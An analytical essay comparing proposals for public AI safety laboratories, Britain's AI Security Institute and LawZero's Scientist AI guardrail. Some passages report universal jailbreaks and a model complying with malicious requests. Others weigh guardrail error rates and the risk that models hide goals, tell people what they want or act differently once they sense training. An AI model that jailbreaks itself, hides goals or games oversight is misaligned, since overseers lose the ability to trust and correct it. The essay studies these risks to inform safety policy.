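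Those strategists needed to know how destructive a bomb was and how fast it could arrive, but didn't need any uranium. Wallsten believes the same holds for AI, because his questions are about companies and governments. One is whether a company will keep a safety promise that costs it money, which no test of a model would predict. He points out that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment not to train models above certain levels of capability without proven safeguards, citing competitive pressure.

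His second reason for doing without access is that a body that depends on companies' goodwill tends to produce comfortable agreement. He also thinks government institutes test models partly because tests are easy to count, and that they may neglect harder questions as a result. That is a fair warning for any evaluation laboratory, though a dangerous capability can be easy to measure and still important.

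The institute would have ten senior scholars and four junior ones, plus 20 to 30 visitors a year who stay for three to six months. With editors, managers and support staff, it would have 26 permanent employees. Wallsten budgets $11.62 million a year, including $4.8 million for research, of which only $300,000 is for computing and data. He would put the institute well away from any capital city so that scholars would spend less time with the officials they write about. AI companies and foundations would fund a $250 million endowment and could never take the money back. Drawing 5% of it each year would cover the budget.

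Such an institute could do useful work from public documents. Wallsten cites a 2025 study in which Sam Coggins and colleagues analysed OpenAI's published safety framework and found that it lets the chief executive override safety decisions. But a scholar without inside access can't learn whether the chief executive has ever done so, or whether a model that passed the company's tests should have passed. One of the institute's main products would be a yearly assessment of whether such frameworks change what companies do, and for this it would often have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

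Wallsten lists objections to his own proposal in a section called "Why This Might Be Wrong". One is that heavy rules may protect the biggest companies from new competitors. Another is that AI may be so mixed up with ordinary computing that controlling it would mean controlling nearly everything digital. These first two objections are to regulation, so they do little to weaken the case for his institute, which would study whether regulation is worth having.

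Other objections are more fundamental. Governments might do better to adapt what they know from aviation safety or arms control, and Wallsten accepts that the money would then be "misdirected". Several institutes might also do better than one, but he replies that too few people work on these questions to fill several. Finally, AI may not pose one well-defined problem, as nuclear weapons did, and order may have to emerge piecemeal, as it did on the internet. Wallsten can't rule this out. He answers that most of the objections presuppose the analysis he wants to pay for, which is a little too convenient, because almost any doubt about an institute could become a reason to fund it. His better answer is that an unnecessary institute would waste about $12 million a year. He would also revise or abandon the design if the institute had informed no decision after five years.

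Timing is a bigger weakness than he acknowledges. RAND's ideas took about fifteen years to develop, and his proposed institute wouldn't reach full size until its fourth or fifth year. He says the speed of AI makes good foundations more urgent, but it may also mean they aren't ready in time.

### What the money buys

The gap between these budgets comes mainly from computing. According to CFG's early 2025 figures, the EU limits spending on computing at a single "AI factory", a centre that serves start-ups and academics, to €400 million. That would buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips, at €80,000 each. At that price, Wallsten's entire yearly budget would buy fewer than 150. OpenAI and its rivals were building clusters of more than 100,000 chips, and 100,000 would cost €8 billion at the same price, excluding staff and electricity.

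Very few funders other than governments and large companies can pay for a cluster of that size, and both will want a say in how the laboratory uses it. The designs that train frontier models therefore give control to member states, companies or both. Wallsten's institute avoids this pressure because it needs few resources, but it can't test a model, build a guardrail or stop an attack.

A laboratory can take a middle course, on far less than CFG's budget, by testing other people's models or by building a guardrail without training the most capable model in the world. This course becomes more limited the more often Bengio is right that defenders need AI as capable as the attacker's. In those cases, a defensive laboratory will eventually need a frontier developer's computing budget and will face the pressures that come with it.

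### Which designs fit the description?

The two yearly costs in the table differ by a factor of about a thousand.

| Design | Task | Size and yearly cost | Needs access to developers' models? | Secrecy | Who governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFG's CERN for AI | Build trustworthy general-purpose AI | 3,000 staff; €10–12 billion in each of the first three years | No, trains its own | Open where responsible, secure where necessary | Member states |
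| Brundage's coalition | Secure frontier AI, then build it | Very large, highly secure data centres | No, developers are members | Weights secret, organisation open | Companies and countries together |
| MAGIC | Be the only builder of advanced AI | One site, or fewer than ten linked laboratories | No, it has a monopoly | Very strict | States that sign the treaty |
| Joint high-containment laboratory | Contain and study very advanced AI | One shared facility | Would hold the riskiest AI itself | Strict | Participating countries |
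| Wallsten's institute | Analyse rules, incentives and competition | 26 permanent staff; $11.62 million | No | Publishes its research | Independent trustees |

None of the five is clearly independent, non-profit and publicly funded all at once. The closest match among the wider set of proposals is the treaty-based public laboratory described in *Science|Business*, which would take no money from industry and answer to no single government. Bengio's network, as proposed, also has all three features, although he left open how to enforce its independence.

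CFG's laboratory would be largely publicly funded, but its private partners and licence income make its non-profit status less clear, and its member states would make the final decisions. EFAI is a non-profit with public computing and substantial private funding. MAGIC and the joint laboratory would be independent of companies and of any single government, but not of their member governments as a group. MAGIC's scientists could also be imprisoned for publishing prohibited material. Brundage's coalition is the least like an independent, non-profit, publicly funded laboratory, since it includes the developers and might not be a non-profit.

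Wallsten's institute is independent and non-profit but is funded mainly by private money. A government could pay for the endowment instead, at a cost not much above what Canada and Germany have promised LawZero. The institute would then be publicly funded too, but it still couldn't test any models.

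## How well do laboratories inside government work?

Several governments already have laboratories that test AI models, though on a smaller scale than most of these designs. None is fully independent, since each answers to a minister. Britain's is the most useful case because it has served three prime ministers from two parties, long enough to show how politics can affect a laboratory.

### A start-up inside a ministry

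In 2023 the UK's Conservative government, led by Rishi Sunak, gave £100 million to a taskforce on advanced AI. That November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments had to understand AI better before they could make good policy on it. The institute would gather evidence on the risks and build technical tools, so that progress in AI would not take the country by surprise.

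The AI Security Institute (AISI) began as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). A directorate is legally part of its department, so ministers can change its task, budget or name without passing a law. Within those limits, AISI's founders tried to run it like a start-up. It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also funds outside research with more than £15 million in grants.

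Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell are the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI). Until September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would step back from both jobs for personal reasons, and become AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Her double role meant she could take the institute's findings directly to the prime minister. It also meant she was helping the government attract AI investment while she was responsible for finding out how dangerous AI is.

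### What the institute has found

In a 2026 study, AISI measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. It tested leading models of both kinds on cyber tasks and looked for earlier closed models that performed about as well as the newest open ones. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open Chinese models, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

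This number helps a government estimate how long defenders have between a company releasing a model with a new hacking skill and anyone being able to download a similar model and strip out its safeguards. But it comes from a few models and one kind of skill, and it measures the gap in time rather than ability. If closed models now improve faster than they did in 2025, a model five months behind today could be further behind in skill than a model eight months behind was then.

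AISI has also studied persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, Science, December 2025) measured how far the opinions of nearly 77,000 British adults moved when they discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models. Extra training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. Making a model larger or letting it tailor its arguments to the person had less effect. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Few outside laboratories could pay for an experiment of that size, and a company has little reason to publish the result.

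AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round a model's safeguards on many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested. These jailbreaks had become harder to find, though. Experts took minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, but hours in another released six months later.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, an opinion article by Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. This is the most direct evidence that AISI makes models safer, but it is hard to weigh without knowing how many of the vulnerabilities the companies fixed or would have found anyway.

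### From safety to security

In February 2025 Keir Starmer's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). AISI also gained a team on criminal misuse. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Security Matters that the institute had focused on security from the start.

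Hogarth's account is only partly right, since the founding document put both safety and security in scope. Critics saw the change as a loss. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* cited a new partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign of a turn towards military and intelligence uses of AI, which have serious security risks of their own. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes The Register, a technology news site, which joked that Britons could enjoy their biased, racist AI as long as they didn't use it for terrorism or sex crimes.

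In October 2025, the government answered a question about AISI from a member of the House of Lords. The answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, listed cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse, and risks from autonomous systems. The list omits bias, so The Register's criticism had some merit, but it includes autonomous systems, the part of "safety" that worries Bengio most. The institute's work narrowed with the new name, but it still covers more than crime.

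### The money of October 2026

On 24 October 2026, shortly before the Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI another £120 million to test new systems and develop technical standards. It gives no period for this sum. Spread over three years, the money would add £40 million a year, or about 60%, to the institute's present £66 million a year, but only 18% if spread over ten.

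The Treasury also announced £165 million to counter biological threats. Of this, £100 million will pay for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track dangerous pathogens. The other £65 million will strengthen surveillance and pay for medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs. Few governments have announced anything closer to the defensive work Bengio wanted, and this work doesn't need an AI smarter than the attacker's.

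OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in model credits, potentially twice what the taxpayer is putting in. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology, will be partners. In its description of the lab, the Treasury doesn't say how long the credits last, which models they cover, whether the companies can withdraw them or who will govern the lab.

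These terms matter because a laboratory can normally spend credits only on the donor's models, and supplying those models may cost the donor much less than the list price. Scientists who build their methods around two companies' models will find it expensive to switch when the credits run out. The conflict of interest is milder than it would be at AISI, which judges the donors' products. That would change if ministers asked the lab whether one of those products could help somebody make a pathogen.

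### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

The same package includes £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre, which will use AI to look for weaknesses in the country's infrastructure and economy. Another £60 million will go to a National Cyber Shield, a programme that uses AI agents for defence. That sum includes a £25 million fund for British companies working on such defences.

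Governments need defences against AI-assisted attacks. In late November a cyberattack forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

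It is less clear that Britain needs another organisation to find software flaws. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws its AI has found in other people's software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) described a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed. The true share may be higher, because a maintainer can repair a flaw before anyone updates the list. Some of the remaining flaws may also be too minor to matter. Still, people to write, check and install repairs are scarcer than people or tools to find flaws.

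Suppose a centre finds 100 flaws a month and maintainers can repair 20, so the backlog grows by 80 a month. If doubling the centre's budget let it find 200, the backlog would grow by 180 a month, although the longer list might help maintainers choose the worst flaws to repair first. Spending the same money on maintainers would do more. Maintainers also have limited time to make repairs. According to AISI's study of open models, four to seven months from now a free model may be able to find flaws that only the best closed models can find today.

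A public centre can still do things that a company can't easily do. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that finding vulnerabilities protects key services only if somebody can identify the affected systems and deploy the fixes. A government can find out which hospitals and power companies run a faulty program, warn them privately and, with the right law, make them act. It can also order its own departments to install fixes, and it can pay volunteers who maintain software that the whole economy uses.

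British ministers have been slower on that last step. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes a bill that would require essential services such as health, energy and water to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would raise fines for those that cut corners on security. Ministers have committed only to reviewing whether the new rules should apply to government services, which is odd after the DWP attack. The vulnerability centre will be worth £70 million if it spends much of its effort on repairs, but probably not if it mainly adds to the list of known vulnerabilities.

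### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister on 29 November, and he asked them to publish the letter the next day. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), they warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months". Companies increasingly use AI to build their next models.

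They also wrote that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence these will be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they said they were "highly uncertain" about this.

The letter shows how quickly a laboratory inside government can get political attention. Burnham repeated the letter's conclusion to a parliamentary committee within a day. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. AISI is to publish details of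 new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

It is harder to tell from the letter how independent AISI is. The warning was awkward for a government that had promoted AI five weeks earlier as a source of growth for every part of the country, which suggests that the directors felt free to be blunt. But it also supported an announcement that Burnham was about to make, and he chose when to make the letter public. AISI's independence will be better tested when it reaches a conclusion that a prime minister doesn't want to hear.

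### Is the institute fit for purpose?

By October 2026 British politicians were openly asking how well laboratories inside government work. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described AISI as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress while treading "a delicate path" as demands for regulation grew.

AISI's defenders have a good case on research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the institute "highly effective" and note that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Several of those bodies, and independent evaluators in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. The MPs on the business committee agree that AISI is an internationally recognised centre of expertise.

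The same MPs also make the strongest case against relying on AISI. It isn't a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. It has no guarantee that it will see a model before release, learn about an incident, or persuade a company to act on its assessment when the two disagree. The committee's list of ten gaps in British policy includes the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and of any power to halt a release, so AISI couldn't stop a company from releasing a model it had judged too dangerous.

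The government hasn't settled on an approach to regulating AI. Its October 2025 reply to the Lords said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was more open to compulsory testing. According to ITPro's *Reports*, he said the government would look at regulation if it seemed likely to help, but didn't want to obsess over the mechanism. Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling in October 2026 to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

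There are reasonable arguments for keeping AISI as it is. Companies may show more to a scientist who offers help than to an inspector who can block a product, and a research body that enforces rules may start to choose questions whose answers will stand up in court over questions that matter. These are reasons to give enforcement powers to a separate regulator, with AISI as its technical adviser, but not reasons to have no regulator. AISI is good at finding out what models can do, and most of the criticism is really that nobody has the power to act on what it finds.

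Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead want AISI to help British companies that test AI become trusted suppliers, in an industry that the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This would make the institute less dependent on early access to models, but would also give it commercial interests to promote. If it had helped a British testing company win contracts, it might be slow to point out that the company's tests were poor.

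Accountability to Parliament is a smaller but more immediate problem. In July 2026 the business committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as it was then called, complained to de Zoete that it had waited almost two months for a reply and AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away. The institute's closeness to ministers may have made it less attentive to the MPs who scrutinise them, though a government reorganisation that summer may also explain the delay.

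### Washington and Ottawa

The American and Canadian institutes began with much less money.

| | Britain | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023, from a taskforce | November 2023 | November 2024 |
| First funding | £100 million for the taskforce | About $10 million | C$50 million over five years |
| Home | Science ministry, then the Cabinet Office | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Industry ministry |
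| Change of name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | – |
| Main development by late 2026 | £120 million more | American agencies review new models first | Larger public commitment to LawZero |

The American institute is the clearest example of how a change of government can affect a laboratory. President Biden's administration created it, and President Trump's renamed it less than five months after taking office. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that people had for too long used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre was to work with companies on voluntary standards, test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, examine foreign AI for security problems, and resist foreign rules that might burden American companies.

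The centre still tests models, so Wallsten's reading of the change as a switch from safety to deregulation goes too far if it means that testing stopped. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, the Chinese developer. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The finding is valuable and there is no obvious reason to doubt the figures, but it is also the one an administration competing with China would most like to publish. The more serious worry is that a government can choose whose models its scientists test, even if it leaves them free to measure accurately.

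American politics has also affected the British institute. In August Narayan said that only Britain and the United States could test frontier models before release. In September, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. British access returned after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a sign that the Trump administration was softening towards international work on AI safety. British politics had not caused the interruption, and no British minister could have ended it alone.

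Canada has taken a different course, backing an outside laboratory as well as its own. Its institute has C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. Canada and Germany have together committed up to six times that five-year budget to LawZero, which is outside government. That could reflect confidence in Bengio as much as any view about whether laboratories should be inside government, but it will make Canada a useful comparison.

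These institutes and others formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. It too has since dropped "safety" from its name, and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests and agree on methods, which lets smaller countries learn from larger ones and makes results easier to compare. The network falls far short of the balance of power Bengio wanted, since in September one member's government was able to cut off another member's access to the models that member tests.

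### What a government gives and can take back

Some kinds of testing are very hard to do outside government. To judge whether a chatbot's advice on making a nerve agent would work, a tester may need classified knowledge, and then can't publish the details. AISI can do this work because of its ties with the intelligence and defence agencies, which worried the AI Now Institute. A non-profit would need the government's clearance to do the same.

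A laboratory inside government also gains authority from the people it serves. When Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the days before his announcement, he could offer them AISI's help and press them on their own research. The director of an outside laboratory with the same evidence might wait months for such a conversation, and couldn't introduce legislation afterwards.

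The disadvantage is that the laboratory's position depends on whoever is in office. Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished DSIT in his first week. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quotes a consultant who had given up on getting any work done with officials before September or October. In September, some former DSIT staff still didn't know where they would work, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). The web page where AISI published its letter in November still described the institute as part of DSIT.

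AISI gained from the upheaval. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved it to the centre of government, close to the prime minister, and three months later it was promised more money. Over three years and two changes of prime minister, AISI has fared far better politically than its American counterpart. This is in large part because both main parties have so far wanted Britain to lead on AI safety, and nothing in AISI's constitution would protect it if one of them changed its mind.

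Starmer's government had planned some protection. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records the government's promise to establish the institute through an act of Parliament. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* discusses a bill that would also have made it an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but don't run day to day. Parliament could still have abolished such a body, but only after a public debate and a vote. Without that law, Burnham could move the institute in his first week, and a successor who thought less of it could close it just as quickly.

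## What is LawZero doing with public money?

LawZero is a non-profit in Montreal that belongs to no government, so no minister can rename it or move it to another department. However, two governments have now offered it far more money than donors gave it in its first months, and it plans to spend that money on Scientist AI. The published case for Scientist AI's safety is a mathematical argument, and most of the experiments that would test it have not yet been done.

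### Donors first, then governments

Mila, a Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded, incubated LawZero before its launch in June 2025. Weights & Biases' *Yoshua Bengio launches a non-profit 'LawZero'* reports initial funding of around $30 million and a team of more than a dozen researchers. The backers included the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. The Gates Foundation's grant followed in August, for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero didn't disclose the amount, but *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that LawZero had by then raised more than US$35 million in total, so the grant was probably about US$5 million or less.

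The following February, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in New Delhi that Ottawa had signed a letter of intent to be a "meaningful backer" of LawZero. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that LawZero wanted to grow to more than 200 staff but couldn't yet say how much money it was seeking. In July, NVIDIA donated computing power, which LawZero said it would use to train and evaluate the core components of Scientist AI.

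On 16 September, Solomon and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, appeared with Bengio at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal, where their governments announced up to C$300 million for LawZero. That is about six times what LawZero had raised by August 2025. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) lists three uses for the money: more scientists, an office in Berlin, and computing in Canada through the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. LawZero has said it spends most of its money on computing, so much of the public money will probably end up with data-centre companies and chipmakers.

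*ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026), the public account of the deal, leaves out important terms, including how the two countries will split the funding, over what period and on what conditions. It also does not mention any right for either government to appoint directors, own the results or use Scientist AI first. The funding is "up to" C$300 million, so LawZero may receive less. The full amount would come to C$100 million a year over three years, or C$30 million a year over ten. If payments depend on milestones, the governments will have some influence over LawZero's research each time a payment is due. If one country provides nearly all the money, the other will be a weak check on that influence.

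LawZero's board is supposed to protect its mission. LawZero lists Bengio as a director, along with Valérie Pisano, who runs Mila, and Sir John Rose, a former chief executive of Rolls-Royce. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, was the first member of a separate advisory council. These people could stand up to a minister, but they may find it harder to stand up to Bengio, who runs the research, sits on the board that oversees it and founded Mila.

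LawZero's team page also lists the founder of METR and the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. Their advice would be valuable, but METR and the institute are two of the organisations best placed to test LawZero's guardrail, and either would have to disclose the connection if it did so.

### How Scientist AI would work

Developers usually train a chatbot to imitate human writing, then reward it for answers people approve of. LawZero argues that both stages can produce goals nobody intended. The model may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, from the text, and it may learn from the rewards to tell people what they want to hear. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares his alternative to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

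The work starts with the training data. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes entering verified measurements, proofs and the output of computer programs as facts, and everything else as "communication acts", records that somebody said something at a certain place and time. If a blogger writes that a drug cures migraines, the data would show only that the blogger wrote it.

"The drug works" then becomes a hypothesis that might explain the records. If ten people who have never met all report that their migraines stopped, this hypothesis would explain all ten reports. But if all ten sell the drug, their desire to make money would explain the reports about as well, so the probability that the drug works should fall. A model that only imitated the reports would repeat the claim whether or not the ten people sold the drug.

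LawZero would train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability that any such statement is true, given some starting beliefs and all the data. Statisticians call this probability a Bayesian posterior. No computer can calculate it exactly for every statement, so the network would approximate it. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, would propose possible explanations, the Predictor would estimate how likely each one is, and the system would average the results. People could read and check the explanations.

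The Predictor also must not learn to make its own forecasts come true. LawZero's example is a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. A model could learn to do the same if its developer scored it on what happened after it gave its answers. LawZero would therefore score the Predictor only against a fixed set of past records, which its answers can't change. It calls this rule consequence-invariance. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of an answer when asked, but training would never reward it for giving answers that lead to one effect rather than another.

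The guardrail uses the same Predictor. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before releasing that number, the system estimates the probability that the answer would lead to a harm on the designers' list, and the probability of the same harm if it gave no answer. If releasing the answer carries a 30% chance of harm, the system withholds it.

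The formal rule, in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compares log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

added risk = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

The system withholds the answer if the added risk reaches a threshold, α. If the chance of harm from the toxin would be 1% without the answer, the added risk is about 3.7, and the system would withhold the answer at any lower α.

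Measuring added risk in log-odds can lead the guardrail to block one answer and release a far more dangerous one. With α set at 1, it would block an answer that raised the chance of a disaster from one in a million to one in 100,000, an added risk of 2.3. It would release an answer that raised the chance from 30% to 50%, an added risk of about 0.8. Designers can make the rule ignore very small probabilities, but they would also need an absolute limit to block the second answer.

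To guard another AI, Scientist AI would make the same comparison for each action the other AI proposed, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. But blocking an action isn't always safe, because an AI that adjusts a hospital ventilator can kill a patient by doing nothing. Bengio and colleagues accept this and say that such systems need a cautious fallback action instead of a simple refusal.

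### The 2026 safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. LawZero published one for the Predictor in July 2026. It concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by accident, meaning one that would raise the risk of some chosen harm above the designers' limit even with its guardrail on. The main theorem is short:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

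If an enormous number of untrained Predictors with random settings were sorted into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R would be the share of dangerous Predictors in the band where that share is highest. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply the dangerous share of any band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

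The theorem is easy to prove, but showing that R and C are small is hard. The formal conditions require only that C be finite. If C were a billion in the example above, the theorem would show only that the chance was at most 100%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either number in practice.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually damages 100 users, and the guardrail wrongly approves 100 important messages to each. If 1% of Predictors would make any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't depend on independence. The number is still misleading, because errors in neural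 networks tend to occur together. A Predictor that fails to recognise one style of manipulation could miss it in every conversation, so a single flaw might cause all 10,000 mistakes.

Some disasters can result from fewer than 10,000 mistakes. For example, one approved answer might give a skilled attacker the missing step in making a pathogen. The safety case covers harms that take many errors or very large ones, so it gives less assurance against this kind of attack.

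The argument that C is small is better. If training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, there is no obvious reason why it would seek out the dangerous ones. But LawZero would have to be strict about this once it had customers. Companies normally fix a product by watching how it performs and choosing the version that does best. Under the safety case, LawZero can't choose between versions of the Predictor based on what happened after release, although it could add those events to the data for a later training run.

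For the case to hold, the data must also contain enough information to recognise the danger, and nobody may have slanted the data or the starting beliefs. A perfectly honest Predictor must be safe behind its guardrail. Checking answers one at a time doesn't guarantee this, because thousands of answers that each add a little risk could together add a lot. LawZero also needs a reliable way to sort facts from communication acts, and the paper sets out requirements for this step but doesn't supply a finished algorithm.

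Another difficulty is getting a model to report what it has worked out, which researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer should help with anything the Predictor can put into words. Bengio and colleagues concede that knowledge the network can't express in sentences might stay hidden, and that they have solved only part of this problem.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger systems built on the Predictor. Most of the harm AI has done so far falls into these groups. The work still has value because it addresses hidden goals, the danger Bengio fears most and the one ordinary testing is least likely to find.

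The paper reports no test of a working guardrail, but it describes an experiment that could refute its claim that R is small. Researchers would train many Predictors, group them by accuracy and search each group for dangerous ones. The claim would be wrong if they found many. If they found none, that would be encouraging but not proof, since the search might have missed some.

LawZero has published experiments on a related problem. In one listed on its research page, Fornasiere and colleagues disturbed the internal workings of open models and asked them which sentence had been affected. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances is a common training technique, so a model might be able to notice that it is in training and behave differently. That is a good reason to want an AI that gains nothing by pretending, but the experiment isn't evidence that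 LawZero can build one.

### A million actions

An honest guardrail can still make many mistakes. Suppose AI agents at a large company take a million actions, 100 of them harmful. The guardrail catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would block 95 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, and let five harmful ones through. Although the guardrail sounds very accurate, fewer than one in 100 of the actions it blocked would be harmful.

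Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The error rates in this table are all invented, and the middle row shows the guardrail just described.

| Threshold | Harmful actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | False alarms per harmful action blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 12 |
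| Middle: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 105 |
| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly flags 5% | 99 | 1 | 49,995 | 505 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the strict one would stop four more harmful actions and almost 40,000 more harmless ones. If each false alarm cost $5 of somebody's time, the company would pay about $50,000 for each extra harmful action it stopped. That would be worth paying to prevent the release of a pathogen, but not to prevent a rude email. It therefore makes sense to set a strict threshold for a few catastrophic harms and a loose one for the rest. LawZero's design allows this because designers specify the harm before they set the threshold.

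Better engineering can reduce both kinds of mistake but can't always eliminate them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that a guardrail can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the rule. For rules with no such algorithm, a guardrail that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof doesn't establish how often those permitted outputs would come up, so a guardrail could still have very few false alarms.

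Companies would notice the guardrail's false alarms long before they noticed the disasters it prevented. An agent may take 100 actions to finish one job. If the guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt about 63% of harmless jobs at least once. At 0.1%, it will interrupt about 10%. The company loses customers over these interruptions, but other people often suffer most of the harm from a missed attack. A company that chooses its own threshold will therefore tend to set it too loosely.

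The guardrail would be easier to sell as a second check on actions that a cheap filter has already flagged. If the filter had the middle row's error rates and flagged 10,094 actions, and Scientist AI checked only those with the same error rates, together they would block about 90 harmful actions and 100 harmless ones. They would miss about ten harmful actions instead of five, but nearly half of the blocked actions would be harmful. This works only if the two systems make different mistakes, so the filter shouldn't be a smaller copy of Scientist AI.

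Attackers can improve their odds by trying again. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the surrounding software would have to show it the earlier attempts. LawZero plans for Scientist AI to examine the history of the system it guards.

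### Three objections

A few lines of code can turn a predictor into an agent. The code lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate which is most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action and repeats the process. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use the Predictor in this way, but reply that the goal would then be in separate code that people can inspect, and that the guardrail would check each action.

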